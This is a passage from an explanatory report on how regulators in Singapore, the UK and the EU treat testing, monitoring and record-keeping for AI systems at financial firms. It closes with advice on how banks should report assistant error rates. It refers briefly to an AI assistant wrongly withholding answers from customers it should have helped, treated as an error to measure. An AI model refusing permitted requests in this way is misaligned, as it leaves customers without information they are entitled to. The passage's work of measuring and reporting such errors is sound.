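Regulators have so far asked for testing, monitoring and records in general terms. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess the risk of each, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority relies on its existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Its Consumer Duty already requires firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, which control pairs help to measure. In 2025, the regulator also set up a scheme in which firms can test AI in live conditions with its support.

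The EU's AI Act will require firms to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The high-risk category includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but an assistant that only answers account questions will generally fall outside it. The GDPR still applies, and the Irish decision against Permanent TSB gives the most concrete guidance on the monitoring it requires.

Since June 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has required organisations to make it easy to submit complaints about personal data and to acknowledge each one within 30 days. This should expose more wrongful disclosures, but it will do less for people who never learn that the AI should have answered them.

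These measures don't set a maximum rate for either error or specify how many executors a bank should include in its tests, so the bank has to choose those numbers and be ready to defend them. It should publish any error rate together with the number of trials, the mix of customers and the rate of wrongful withholding.
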